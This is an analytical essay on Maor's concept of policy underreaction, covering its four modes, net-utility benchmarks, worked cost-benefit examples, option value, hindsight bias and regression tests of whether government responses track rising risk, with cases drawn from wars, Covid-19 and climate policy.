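# Measuring government underreaction to escalating warnings about emerging technologies

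## What is policy underreaction?

Policy underreaction is a political science term for a government's failure to respond to a growing risk, or a response that is too slow or too small. Scholars have applied it to wars, financial crises, natural disasters and climate change. Critics say governments are also underreacting to new technologies, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date), because they appear to do little while specialists issue increasingly strong warnings. This accusation is hard to prove because it depends on claims about both the risk and the response.

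The political scientist Moshe Maor defined policy underreaction in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014) as a systematically slow or insufficient response by policymakers, or no response at all, to increased risk or opportunity. Earlier writers had mentioned "too little" and "too late" patterns of policy, but according to Maor, none had developed the idea into a proper concept.

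By risk Maor means, for the most part, bad outcomes whose probability someone can measure or at least learn about. He leaves out events that nobody knows how to describe. For new technologies that boundary runs through the middle of the subject, since some harms come with a record to estimate from and others have none. A government that failed to prepare for a harm nobody could have described has not underreacted in his sense, however badly things turn out. The risk must also have increased. If a country tolerates the same number of road deaths for thirty years, its government may be negligent, but the case falls outside his framework, which covers neither constant nor shrinking risks. (It also sets opportunities aside, although the definition mentions them.)

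Among growing risks, Maor looks only at those that come with repeated, escalating warnings, partly because a series of warnings lets an observer follow the trend in the response. Repetition also changes what policymakers know. As warnings accumulate, the nature and direction of the risk become more predictable, and at least some policymakers can see it coming. They also learn how much freedom they have to act, because over months of dealing with opponents of a change they find out how much power those opponents really have. A minister can therefore plead ignorance of the danger and the obstacles less plausibly after a fifth warning than after a first.

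In Maor's framework, the policy response should match the severity of the risk. Severity here means how bad the risk is at a given date, by some stated measure of likelihood and harm. Judging the match requires a benchmark, a response that would have been sufficient and timely. Maor expresses the shortfall as the difference in net utility between the actual policy and that benchmark. He acknowledges that the benchmark is hard to find, and in a later encyclopaedia article, *Disproportionate policy response* (2017), he calls the proportionate response a problematic counterfactual.

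Maor gives the word "systematically" less attention than it deserves. On an ordinary reading, it means that underreaction must be a pattern rather than a single lapse, such as a report left in an inbox over a weekend. Some of his own examples do not meet that standard.

### Warnings, severity and responses

Suppose a dam has a crack in it. The severity of the risk depends on how likely the dam is to burst and how many people live below it. An inspector's letter about the crack is a warning, and lowering the reservoir is a response. Each of the three can change without the others. If the crack widens all winter and nobody inspects it, severity rises but no warning arrives. A nervous new inspector might instead send three increasingly urgent letters about a crack that has not widened. A water authority that files those letters away has ignored escalating warnings, but it has not underreacted,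 because the risk did not grow.

Maor borrows his account of a warning from research on company profit warnings, which describes a warning as "a pure information event". It changes what people know but not the hazard itself. He also notes that warnings can be tactical or strategic, can give a single estimate, a range or no numbers at all, and vary in credibility. Counting warnings is therefore a poor way to measure severity. A government may learn very little from ten open letters if their writers were repeating what they had read in each other's letters, while one careful measurement can completely change its estimate.

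A government might also respond promptly to every warning and still fall behind the risk, if the warnings came late or understated it. Another government might do nothing about a risk that was rising undetected. Its inaction would fit the wording of Maor's definition, which mentions only increased risk, but not the class of cases he studies. Whether it deserved blame would depend on whether it should have been looking for the risk.

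Overreaction, the opposite of underreaction, is a policy that imposes costs on society without benefits to offset them. Both are disproportionate, because their costs do not fit their benefits or their means do not fit their ends. One can follow the other, sometimes within a single episode. Maor, for example, treats a 2010 Israeli naval operation as a gross overreaction that resulted from an underreaction during the planning.

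Policy underreaction is different from policy failure. Maor says that he deliberately kept value judgement out of the concept, and that an underreaction may turn out to be a policy success or a failure. This seems to conflict with his statement that underreaction implies inefficiency. The two claims are compatible if success has more than one dimension, and Maor adopts a scheme that separates a policy's political success from the success of its programme and process. For example, a weak flood plan can help a government survive an election but fail to protect a town from flooding. An underreaction can also turn out well by luck. If a government ignores a growing hazard that never strikes, the good outcome is weak evidence that the response suited the risk at the time.

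Underreaction describes how a government's response compared with the risk, so it differs from inaction, which describes only how much the government did. A ministry can be very busy and still underreact, and it can be right to do nothing when action would make things worse. Maor cites the policy scholar Allan McConnell, who distinguished deliberate, reluctant and unintentional inaction but warned that outsiders may be unable to tell them apart because they cannot know what the decision-makers were thinking. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson describe another kind, drift, which matters a good deal for technology. Drift occurs when rules stay the same while circumstances change, so that the rules have a different and sometimes weaker effect, and efforts to update them fail.

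### Four modes

Maor's main contribution is a typology with two dimensions. The first is whether policymakers estimate the increased risk accurately or underestimate it. Even intelligent policymakers can underestimate risk, since psychologists have found that people tend to misjudge how separate chances add up, and that they anchor on an early figure and adjust too little. The second dimension is whether the main constraint on policy change lies inside or outside the policymakers' own organisation. An internal constraint may be the organisation's structure, decision rules or norms, or a faction with a veto. An external constraint may be a court, a legislature, a constitution, a foreign power or the political culture. Combining the two dimensions gives four modes of underreaction.

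| | Main constraint inside the organisation | Main constraint outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk estimated accurately** | Directed underreaction: small, self-initiated steps in one direction | Forced underreaction: small adjustments within limits that an outside actor sets |
| **Risk underestimated** | Symbolic underreaction: gestures of concern without material change | No action |

In directed underreaction, policymakers know how severe the risk is and want to act on it, but their organisation's habits and procedures limit them to partial adjustments. Better information would therefore not speed them up. Maor's example is Israel's preparation for the flotilla that tried to break the naval blockade of Gaza in May 2010. The army's chief of staff had warned ministers that passengers would resist violently, but the prime minister never told the National Security Council to draw up an integrated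 policy. Nine passengers died when Israeli forces took over one of the ships, the *Mavi Marmara*.

Forced underreaction also starts from an accurate estimate. Policymakers may be able to change course radically, but they expect an outside actor to punish them for it, so they do only what that actor will tolerate. On 6 October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's prime minister Golda Meir turned down a pre-emptive air strike and called up the reserves instead, because she feared that the United States would not help a country that appeared to have started the fighting.

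In symbolic underreaction, policymakers misjudge the risk and see no need for substantial change. Their organisation's routines do not prompt them to reconsider, but they are willing to reassure people who feel threatened. A familiar example is politicians touring a disaster area and promising money. Maor's case is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, which supervised the large investment banks through a voluntary programme. It did not foresee that Bear Stearns could fail because lenders deserted it rather than because it was short of capital. During the crisis of 2008, the SEC banned short selling (bets that a share price will fall), clarified an accounting rule and opened lengthy investigations of credit-rating agencies. The legal scholars Davidoff and Zaring judged these steps to be more for show than for substance.

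Under "no action", policymakers underestimate the risk and outside pressures favour inaction. About 30,000 Swedes were in Thailand when the tsunami struck on 26 December 2004, and more than 500 died. The Swedish government did not react for the first 24 hours because it believed that its duty to protect citizens was tied to Swedish territory and that travel agencies should bring people home. Its first planes arrived on 30 December.

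Maor says he picked these cases because their outcomes differ radically, and he calls them plausibility probes. They are useful for illustrating each mode, but they cannot show that beliefs and constraints produce the modes. To show that, he would have needed cases chosen without regard to outcome, including some in which officials underestimated a risk and worked in a rigid organisation but still responded adequately. Someone would also have had to code the beliefs and constraints before looking at the response.

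The cases are also harder to classify than the table suggests, and another analyst with the same documents could swap the SEC and Sweden. The SEC counts as internally constrained because of its low morale and procedures that made tough enforcement cases harder to bring. But Maor also reports that Congress had never given the agency explicit authority over the investment banks' holding companies, which is an external constraint and arguably the larger one. Sweden counts as externally constrained, yet the official commission on the disaster found that the government offices had no efficient organisation for handling serious crises.

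The 1973 case also shows that the classification depends on whose estimate of the risk is used, and when it was made. Eight hours before the war, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, still thought an attack unlikely and refused a full mobilisation. At a meeting two hours later, when it was clear that war was imminent, Meir made the decision that qualifies the case as "forced". Had Maor used an earlier estimate, or Dayan's instead of Meir's, he would have had to record an underestimated risk. Like most research on policymaking, he assumes that policymakers are individuals, but a government contains many individuals, who may disagree about a risk as they did that morning.

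Whether Meir underreacted at all is in some doubt, and the answer depends on the date from which one starts to judge. Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, later argued that if Israel had struck first it would not have received "so much as a nail". If he was right, restraint may have been the best move left that morning, and the underreaction would have come earlier. Maor seems to accept part of this, because the alternatives he lists include full deployment along the borders a few days before the war and serious work on the army's operational plans.

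These cases also fit the definition unevenly. The Swedish government's failure lasted days and the Israeli cabinet's final decision took hours, which are short periods for judging a response "systematically" slow. The Swedish episode began after the tsunami had struck, when the risk was to people who were stranded or injured, so ministers had no long run of escalating warnings to ignore. The flotilla comes closer to the definition, since information about it had been building up since early 2010. But the response Maor thinks would have been appropriate was to let the ships sail on to Gaza, which would have meant less military action than the cabinet chose. An underreaction can therefore be a failure to change the plan, as well as a shortage of force, money or law.

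### Underreaction by choice

The four modes describe officials who misjudge the risk or are held back from acting on it. But Maor already described forced underreaction as a deliberate strategy in 2014, in which the policymaker recognizes both the danger and the obstacle and decides to accept both. He also noted that policymakers who do nothing are harder to blame than those who act.

Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, builds on that asymmetry to propose that political executives sometimes choose disproportionate policies, largely when they are vulnerable to voters. He writes that most scholars instead treat such policies as errors, or as responses that leaders never really intended to implement. An executive who chooses to underreact is trying to avoid blame. A strict new rule has a known author, a date and identifiable losers, whereas harm from a missing rule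 comes later, if at all, and has many possible causes. On this account, underreaction can benefit the politician who chooses it even when it serves the public badly. Maor adds that such policies can at times be effective, and that a deliberate underreaction may lead to a deliberate overreaction.

*The implications of the emerging disproportionate policy perspective* (Maor, 2017) characterises deliberate underreaction as a response designed around cost, with effectiveness secondary or not considered at all. In a London School of Economics blog post summarising his work, Maor divides such choices into doctrine and rhetoric. An underreaction doctrine is a set of principles for pursuing a goal with limited resources and restrained use of state power. His example is the British government's "no-regret" approach to adapting to climate change, which favours measures that help across a range of possible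 futures over measures built for a particular forecast. He reports that flood precautions designed this way failed when the projected winter floods came. Underreaction rhetoric consists of the arguments that accompany such a doctrine, such as that it is better to wait for more information or that policy should not disadvantage certain groups.

Honest policymakers whose responses are proportionate say these things too. Sometimes it is better to wait for more information. A no-regret policy may also be a sensible response to conflicting forecasts, and one bad winter does not show that it was the wrong choice when it was made. Maor recognizes that intent is hard to prove and sets a demanding test. To establish that an underreaction was deliberate rather than a mistake, a scholar should show that policymakers saw the option as disproportionate, that they calibrated the policy's instruments in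 a way very likely to produce a disproportionate response, and that they thought through and debated the decision. He wants firsthand knowledge and eyewitness accounts.

Perception narrows the charge of underreaction more than any other part of the test. A minister who believes that the risk warrants only a light response has not chosen to underreact, even if the response is inadequate by every outside benchmark. She either made an error or disagrees with the benchmarks. Maor's description fits only a minister who knows that the response is too weak and prefers it anyway, and she has strong reasons not to put that in writing.

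### Why the size of a response does not reveal its mode

Suppose three governments receive the same series of warnings about a technology and each publishes a voluntary code of conduct. In the first, the responsible ministry wanted binding rules, but its own procedures allow it only to revise existing guidance a little at a time. In the second, ministers also wanted binding rules but dropped them because a larger trading partner threatened to retaliate. In the third, ministers thought the warnings were overblown and wanted something to show worried voters. The three codes would score the same on any scale of legal force, but in Maor's terms the first is a directed underreaction, the second a forced one and the third a symbolic one.

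If a stronger and convincing warning arrives, the third government may change course, since its mistake was about the risk. The first two will probably carry on as before, because they already believed the warnings. A change of procedure would move the first to act, and a change in the trading partner's position would move the second. Anyone who saw only the codes would have no basis for predicting this, and might well recommend more warnings for all three.

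A complete lack of response is just as ambiguous. Officials may never have grasped the risk, which would make it a case of Maor's "no action". They may instead have understood the risk and chosen not to act in order to avoid blame. Or there may be no underreaction, if the risk has not grown or if no available measure would have reduced it.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs evidence of what policymakers believed about the risk at the time and what stood in their way. A count of laws or a budget line contains neither. The usual sources for beliefs are internal assessments, minutes and testimony. To identify obstacles, the researcher has to examine policymakers' legal powers, who could have blocked them, and whether they tested the obstacle or only assumed it was there. Public statements are weak evidence on both points, because officials who dismissed a warning have a motive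 to say later that they could not act, while those who could not act may say the risk was small to avoid admitting weakness.

Maor could classify his cases only because such records existed. For 1973 he had a summary of the consultation in the prime minister's office on the day the war began, and for Sweden and the flotilla he had the reports of official inquiries. Even these records are incomplete. Israel's State Comptroller found that officials had held critical meetings before the flotilla without taking minutes, so it was unclear afterwards what they had decided.

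## Against what standard is a response too little or too late?

Minutes and testimony can show what officials believed about a risk, but a critic who says they did too little must also say what would have been enough. The arithmetic in Maor's comparison with a benchmark is easy, and the main difficulty is finding numbers for a policy that never happened.

### The net-utility formula

The net utility of a policy is its benefits minus its costs. A policy is an underreaction if its net utility is smaller than that of the benchmark:

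NetU(actual) = B(actual) − C(actual)

NetU(benchmark) = B(benchmark) − C(benchmark)

Underreaction: NetU(actual) − NetU(benchmark) < 0

B stands for benefits and C for costs, and each has an objective and a subjective part. Maor does not define these parts at length, but the objective part seems to cover changes an analyst can count, such as deaths prevented or money spent, and the subjective part what people feel or perceive, such as reassurance or resentment. He does not say how much weight each part should get. Benefits and costs are present values, so the analyst discounts future effects before adding them up. Political gains and losses can count too, as they do in Maor's view of policy success.

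Suppose there is a 10% chance of a harm that would cost society 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 100. A small response costs 10 and removes 30% of the risk, for a benefit of 30. An adequate response costs 40 and removes all of the risk, for a benefit of 100. An excessive response costs 90 and also removes all of the risk, with a further subjective benefit of 5 because it reassures the public.

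| Response | Benefit | Cost | Net utility | Difference from the adequate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Small | 30 | 10 | 20 | −40 |
| Adequate | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Excessive | 105 | 90 | 15 | −45 |

The small and the excessive response both score below the adequate one, so the formula counts both as underreactions, with the excessive one the worse of the two. If an overreaction is a policy whose benefits fail to offset its costs, the excessive response is not one, because its benefits still exceed its costs by 15. The later definition in *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change* (Maor, Tosun and Jordan, 2017) has the same defect. It describes underreaction as a policy with less net utility than a different policy would have had, which is true of every policy except the best one.

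The formula therefore measures how far a response falls short of the best available one, and a separate test is needed to tell whether it did too little or too much. *Incomplete assessments* (Bavli, Sutton and colleagues, 2026), a study of how medical journals judged Covid-19 policy, defines an underreaction as weaker or narrower than the risk warrants, and an overreaction as out of proportion in its scale, stringency or breadth. These definitions work in the example, because the small response removes less risk than the benchmark and the excessive one spends more than it needs to. But an inefficient government might spend 60 and remove only three-tenths of the risk, which is both too much money and too little protection.

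Real policies can be just as hard to classify. Maor, Tosun and Jordan suggest the European Union's Emissions Trading System, a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases, as a possible overreaction. They note that it repeatedly gave electricity generators and heavy energy users too many permits, that the price then crashed, and that some companies made windfall profits by charging their customers for the permits. A climate campaigner could cite the same surplus as proof of underreaction, because it weakened the limit on emissions. Maor, Tosun and Jordan also distinguish a policy's objective, its instruments, the settings of those instruments and the range of people or firms covered. Any of these can be too strict or too lax, so a critic should say which fell short.

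The formula also measures lateness and smallness on the same scale. If a government starts the adequate response halfway through the period of danger, it might prevent only half of the expected harm at the same cost. Its net utility would then be 10, lower than that of the small response made on time.

These verdicts all assume a 10% probability. At 3%, the expected harm is 30. The small response then prevents 9 at a cost of 10, and the adequate one prevents 30 at a cost of 40. Both lose money, and the excessive response loses far more, so the best policy is to do nothing. With these costs, doing nothing is best up to a probability of about 3.3%, the small response is best from there to about 4.3%, and the adequate response is best above that. Experts who put the probability at 3%, 4% and 5% would probably think they broadly agreed, yet each would recommend a different policy and accuse a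 different set of governments of underreacting.

The discount rate can change which response is best even when everyone agrees about the risk. If the harm lies fifty years away and a government must pay for prevention now, an expected harm of 100 has a present value of about 61 at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only about 23 at 3%. The adequate response is therefore best at 1%, but inaction is best at 3%. The weight given to subjective benefits also matters. If the public valued reassurance at 60 instead of 5, the excessive response would beat the adequate one and become the benchmark.

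### Benchmarks that researchers can use

Cost-benefit analysis comes closest to the formula, since the analyst estimates the same quantities for several policies and compares the totals. The analyst must therefore consider the costs of acting, which people otherwise tend to leave out. Bavli and colleagues looked for those costs in the *Lancet* Commission's 2022 report on Covid-19 and in 25 *BMJ* articles about the responses of the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States. References to harm from the measures themselves took up 207 of about 25,000 words in the British series, 101 of about 16,300 in the American and 38 of about 13,000 in the Canadian. None of the *BMJ* articles included a cost-benefit analysis, and the Commission mentioned the idea only in passing. The general message of both journals was that governments could have done more.

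Word counts are a rough measure, and governments may well have done too little in some respects, but a reviewer who leaves out costs cannot show that they did. In the example, the excessive response has benefits of 105 and the adequate one has benefits of 100, so a reviewer who counted only benefits would accuse any government that chose the adequate response of underreacting.

Hafsi and Baba (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the same pandemic. *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction* draws on China, France and Sweden and treats lockdown decisions as overreactions, in which fear and a narrow reliance on epidemiologists left little room for other considerations. Their account of hurried decisions gives reason to suspect overreaction, but a hurried decision can still be right. Only an estimate of the harm the lockdowns caused and prevented could show whether they were overreactions.

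Such estimates are difficult to make. Bavli and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst often has to put a monetary value on life, that a lockdown has interacting effects on health, schooling and trust that last for years, and that the preferred policy may depend on whether one cares most about efficiency, equity or liberty. Refusing to put a value on life does not avoid the problem. Francis Collins, a member of the White House Coronavirus Task Force, later said of the public health outlook, "You attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life." If one benefit is infinite, every response short of the maximum is an underreaction. For a new technology with no record of past harm, the probability of harm may be little more than a guess, and the worked example shows how much the result can depend on a percentage point or two.

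Another option is to compare outcomes with a standard that experts have set. Maor's example is air quality, where an analyst can judge a country's policy by the levels that the World Health Organization recommends. The analyst does not have to estimate what the ideal policy would have cost, and the standard exists before anyone knows the outcome. But a recommended level of air pollution reflects the pollution's effects on health, and it does not show whether a poor country should spend its next billion on cleaner air or on clinics. A city can also stop meeting the standard because the organization tightened it, even though neither the city's air nor its policy has changed.

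Experts have no special authority over that kind of choice. The economist Robert C. Schmidt proposed giving experts a larger part in decisions, and political parties a smaller one, on problems such as pandemics and climate change, where politicians have little incentive to act early. A group of political scientists who also advise the German government rejected the idea in *The lesson learned from COVID-19 and the climate crisis*, arguing that his proposals would have problematic implications. Judging a policy by an expert standard is a much milder step than letting experts make the policy, but both require somebody to decide how much harm is acceptable.

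Climate policy has a benchmark that avoids part of this objection, because governments chose it themselves. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares those goals with countries' pledges and current policies. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C over this century if countries carry out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. Both projections exceed the Paris goals, so governments are collectively underreacting by their own standard. Comparing the two also shows how much of the shortfall comes from weak pledges and how much from pledges not yet carried out.

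The same pledges fall two-thirds further short of a 1.5°C goal than of a 2°C goal. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, UNEP found that full delivery of the unconditional pledges would still leave 2030 emissions 12 gigatonnes above a path to 2°C and 20 gigatonnes above a path to 1.5°C. Changes from one year's report to the next are also hard to interpret. The warming projected under current policies fell by 0.3°C from the previous edition, but UNEP attributed 0.1°C of that to changes in its own method and expected the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves only about 0.1°C that could reflect a stronger response.

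A goal can also become unreachable. Inside Climate News reported in *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that UN secretary-general António Guterres said average warming would pass 1.5°C within the next ten years. If no available policy can prevent that, missing the goal will no longer show which governments tried to meet it. A global gap also has to be divided among countries before it can show that any one of them underreacted, and they disagree about how to divide it.

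A researcher can instead compare a government with its peers. Maor does this for the 2004 tsunami, when Italy ordered its flights bound for Thailand to bring Italians home. He calls that a proportionate response and argues that Sweden could have copied it. The comparison is persuasive because the two governments faced the same disaster in the same week, so Italy's response shows that a faster one was feasible. Comparing peers is less useful when they may all be wrong. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a target of cutting emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. Maor, Tosun and Jordan note that observers could see the Act as an overreaction because it went further than other members of the European Union did. They also write that one could call the world's climate policy as a whole a very large underreaction. If that is right, the Act stood out mainly because the others were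 doing so little.

In the pandemic it was often unclear which peer country to use as a benchmark. *Policy choices and compliance behavior in pandemic times* plots an index of government stringency against infection rates at four dates between March 2020 and March 2021. Countries with similar infection rates, populations and geography often adopted very different policies, while countries with different infection rates adopted similar ones. Norway and Sweden are a well-known pair, and either could be the benchmark by which the other is judged to have responded wrongly. Knowing which country did better would help, but *The pursuit of equity in COVID-19 policy and policymaking*, a review of qualitative research, warns that the measures of success are disputed, and that it is hard to establish what caused one government's success or whether another government faces the same problem.

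Public perceptions are easier to collect. A researcher can ask people whether the government has done too little, and in a democracy their answers matter whether or not they are well founded. But those answers are a poor guide to the risk. Maor, Tosun and Jordan give the example of mixtures of drug residues in rivers and lakes, which endanger aquatic life and may harm human health but have prompted few public calls for regulation, so a survey would find little sense of underreaction. Surveys may err in the other direction when people are frightened or distrustful. Maor suggests in *Disproportionate policy response* that sceptical publics increasingly regard a policy as sufficient only once they see it overshoot. If so, a proportionate response would regularly look like an underreaction in the polls.

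Respondents also differ in what they mean by words like "slow" and "reasonable". To correct for this, Maor recommends anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional cases that every respondent rates on the same scale as the real one. If someone calls a fictional government slow when most respondents call it reasonable, the researcher knows that this person has a stricter standard and can adjust the person's rating of the real government accordingly.

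In vignette experiments, the researcher invents a risk that grows over time, varies the warnings that different participants receive, and records what they would do. One group might get a precise estimate from a trusted source and another a vague range from a doubtful one. Maor would prefer the participants to be actual policymakers. Because the risk is invented, the researcher knows its true severity, which is never the case outside the laboratory. However, participants have no budget to defend, coalition partner to placate or election to lose. These studies can show how warnings affect judgement, but they cannot establish whether a particular government underreacted to a particular risk.

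### Proportionate policy and proportionate politics

Each of these benchmarks reflects someone's view of what matters, and some scholars think this undermines the whole exercise. Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021), in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, accept that Maor's approach captures an imbalance between problems and the measures governments take against them, but argue that it pays too little attention to politics. Policymakers perceive threats both to a programme and to their own political position. A response that looks out of proportion to the problem may be well matched to both kinds of threat together, so Daugbjerg and McConnell conclude that much supposedly disproportionate policy can also be considered proportionate politics.

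Suppose that, in the worked example, the adequate response would probably lose a minister her majority, which she values as a loss of 50. If the analyst enters this as a political cost, the net utility of the adequate response falls from 60 to 10, below the 20 of the small response, so the small response no longer counts as an underreaction. Maor's formula allows this entry because it admits subjective and political costs. An analyst who counted all such costs would find that nearly every politician who acts in her own interest has responded proportionately, and the word underreaction would then apply only to blunders.

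The simplest remedy is to assess the response separately for the society that bears the risk and for the people who choose the policy. The minister's small response then falls 40 short for society but comes out ahead for the policymakers. Daugbjerg and McConnell's claim is a strong explanation of weak policies because it doesn't assume that anyone was stupid or misinformed. (Maor similarly attributes deliberate underreaction to the avoidance of blame.) Their claim is much weaker as a defence of the policy, because the minister's reasons do not make her response adequate.

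Measurement remains the harder problem. Maor, Tosun and Jordan concede that disproportionality has "an inescapably evaluative character". Maor replies to critics that abandoning the subject for lack of a perfect benchmark would mean refusing to do research wherever perfect answers are missing, and that scholars should proceed step by step. This is reasonable, but an imperfect measure is better than none only if its errors do not all run in one direction. Reviewers who count only the harms of doing too little will find underreaction everywhere, and more reviews of the same kind will not correct the error. A charge of underreaction is most convincing when it holds across a wide range of assumptions and against more than one benchmark. An easier task is to use regression to test whether responses rise with severity, which does not require first deciding on the ideal response.

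### When waiting is the right response

A slow response can be the best one. Suppose the 10% in the example is an average because scientists think the probability is equally likely to be 3% or 17%, and a year of research would show which is correct. If the government takes the adequate measure at once, its expected net utility is 60, as before. If it waits and acts only if the probability turns out to be 17%, half the time it will spend 40 to prevent an expected harm of 170, a gain of 130, and half the time it will do nothing. That averages 65. Waiting is better by 5 because it avoids a 50% chance of spending 40 to prevent an expected harm of 30.

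Economists call this kind of advantage an option value, and here small changes in the assumptions can remove it. The calculation assumes that the year of waiting does no damage. If the harm might occur during that year, or if the measure works less well when it starts late, losing just 6% of the benefit would make immediate action the better choice. The calculation also assumes that the government cannot recover the 40 once it has spent it. If it could act now and recover the full amount on learning that the probability was only 3%, it would have no reason to wait. Waiting therefore makes most sense when the policy is hard to undo and the harm is reversible, while the same reasoning favours acting early if the harm is irreversible and the policy can be repealed.

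Some people would apply a different rule to irreversible harm. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for inaction. According to *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, versions of the principle differ on proportionality. The European Commission requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, whereas the 1998 Wingspread Statement does not. Someone who would rather do too much than too little could accept the excessive response in the example and condemn the small one, although the two have almost the same net utility. Critics who agree on every number can therefore still disagree about whether a government underreacted.

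The whole gain from waiting in the example comes from the research. A government that postpones a decision and commissions no research will have the same estimate at the end of the year and less time to use it. Officials who defend a delay on these grounds should be able to say what they expect to learn, by when, and which finding would change their minds. If no likely finding would change the decision, waiting has no value. *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments’ Policy Responses*, which models the first phase of the pandemic, likewise concludes that once a government clearly expects to have to impose hard measures, imposing them at once is always better than delaying. The study found that governments with strong health systems were overconfident and held back, and that fear of economic damage caused further delay. It did not assess whether the hard measures were optimal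 in each country, so it supports a claim about timing more than one about the merits of lockdowns.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now known as the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society can still change its course cheaply, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could have limited car traffic at little expense in 1905, when few people had reason to ask for it, but by 1965 it had to deal with suburbs that people could reach only by car.

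In the example, each year of waiting improves the probability estimate but raises the cost of an adequate response. There may be no date at which a government is both well informed and able to act at low cost. This is a problem for Maor's benchmark of a "sufficient and timely" response, because a response early enough to be inexpensive may rest on very little evidence. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, so that society can still fix its mistakes when it discovers them. By that standard, a government could underreact by letting a technology become entrenched, even if it had no proof of harm at the time. Disputes over whether to regulate frontier AI before better evidence arrives are largely about how much waiting would improve the estimate and how much it would raise the cost.

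### Judging the decision after the outcome

Most verdicts of underreaction come after something has gone wrong. People who know how an episode ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An investigator who knows that a dam burst will wonder how anyone could have missed the inspector's letter, even though the same file may contain forty letters about dams that are still standing.

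If a hundred governments each face a 3% chance of the harm in the example and each do nothing, which is the right decision at that probability, about three will suffer the disaster anyway. Those three will probably hold inquiries and the other ninety-seven will not, so a researcher who studies inquiries will see only governments that ignored a warning and then suffered a disaster. If the probability is instead 10%, doing nothing is a serious underreaction, but about ninety of the hundred governments will escape harm and hardly anyone will investigate them. Successful prevention is just as easy to misjudge, because the government has spent money and no disaster has occurred to justify the expense.

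Maor points out that hindsight bias affects policymakers as well as their critics. To learn from experience, policymakers have to compare what happened with what they expected, which they cannot do if they misremember their expectations. He suggests that officials with this bias may come to underestimate volatile risks and overestimate constant or declining ones, so a government may misread one episode and then respond badly to the next.

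Genuine changes in knowledge cause a related problem. Maor, Tosun and Jordan observe that a policy perceived as an overreaction at one time may later look proportionate, or even too weak. The evidence for a human role in climate change was weaker in the late 1980s than in 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported a strong case for it. A fair judgement of a 1988 policy has to use the evidence of 1988, including whatever the government could have found out by looking. Judging the policy by later evidence is legitimate when deciding what it should be now.

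It is best to fix the benchmark before the outcome is known. During the pandemic, *How the Stringency of the COVID-19 Restrictions Influences Motivation for Adherence* recommended a "corona barometer" for Belgium, citing Ireland and New Zealand as examples. Each colour would stand for a set of measures that come into force when an indicator, such as the number of people in hospital, crosses a threshold agreed in advance. The barometer was mainly meant to make restrictions predictable for the public, but such a scheme also records the date on which a response fell due, so researchers can later measure underreaction by counting the days until the response came.

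Officials can still set a threshold too high or choose an indicator that changes only after the damage has begun. A threshold also requires something to count. Hospitals could report their number of Covid-19 patients every day, but for a technology whose worst effects have not yet occurred, officials and researchers would first have to agree on what to count.

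## How do researchers test whether responses track severity over time?

Where officials do have something to count, such as deaths or unemployed workers, researchers can check whether the response grew as the problem did. They usually do this with regression, which finds the line that best fits a set of observations. In its simplest form the line is:

R(t) = a + b × S(t − k) + e(t)

R(t) is the response at date t, S(t − k) is severity k weeks or years earlier, and e(t) is the part of the response that the line does not explain.

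For a city that sprays against mosquitoes, severity could be the number of dengue cases per month. The level, a, is what the city spends when there have been no cases. The response slope, b, is how much more it spends for each additional case. The response lag, k, is how long the extra spending takes to follow a rise in cases. The residual, e, is how much more or less the city spends in a given month than its usual pattern predicts.

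Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. A city that sprays at full strength all year has a slope of zero, and so does a city that never sprays, so only the level distinguishes them. A city can also have a steep slope and still spend the money too late, after the mosquito season. Residuals are especially easy to misread because regression fits the line to what the city actually did, so they average zero even if the city spends a tenth of what it should every month. A negative residual shows that the city spent less than it usually does at that number of cases, but not whether its usual spending is enough. When researchers fit one line to many cities, a negative residual means that a city did less than others with the same number of cases, and if every city does too little, some will still lie above the line. To learn how much spending would have been enough, researchers need a benchmark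 from outside the equation.

Researchers usually look for the lag by fitting the equation with several values of k and comparing the results. This does not work for a risk that grows at a steady rate. If cases double every month and the city spends the right amount one month late, its spending is always half of what the current cases call for. A prompt city that spent half as much per case would produce identical figures. The two cities' figures differ only once growth speeds up, slows down or reverses. The lag is therefore much easier to find in an epidemic that comes in waves than in a danger that has only ever risen.

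### A high correlation and a falling response

In the following example, severity doubles from each date to the next, while the response rises by one unit.

| Date | Severity | Response | Response per unit of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |

The response per unit of severity fell from 1 to 0.31, even though the correlation between severity and response is about 0.93, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. An analyst who looked only at the correlation would miss this decline and report that the government tracked the risk closely. If one unit of response was right at the first date and the need grew in step with severity, the government should have reached 16 units by the last date, but it reached 5.

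Correlation is high whenever the points lie near a rising line, even a shallow one. The best-fitting line here starts at about 1.5 and rises by only 0.24 for each unit of severity. Proportionality is stricter because it requires a constant ratio of response to severity.

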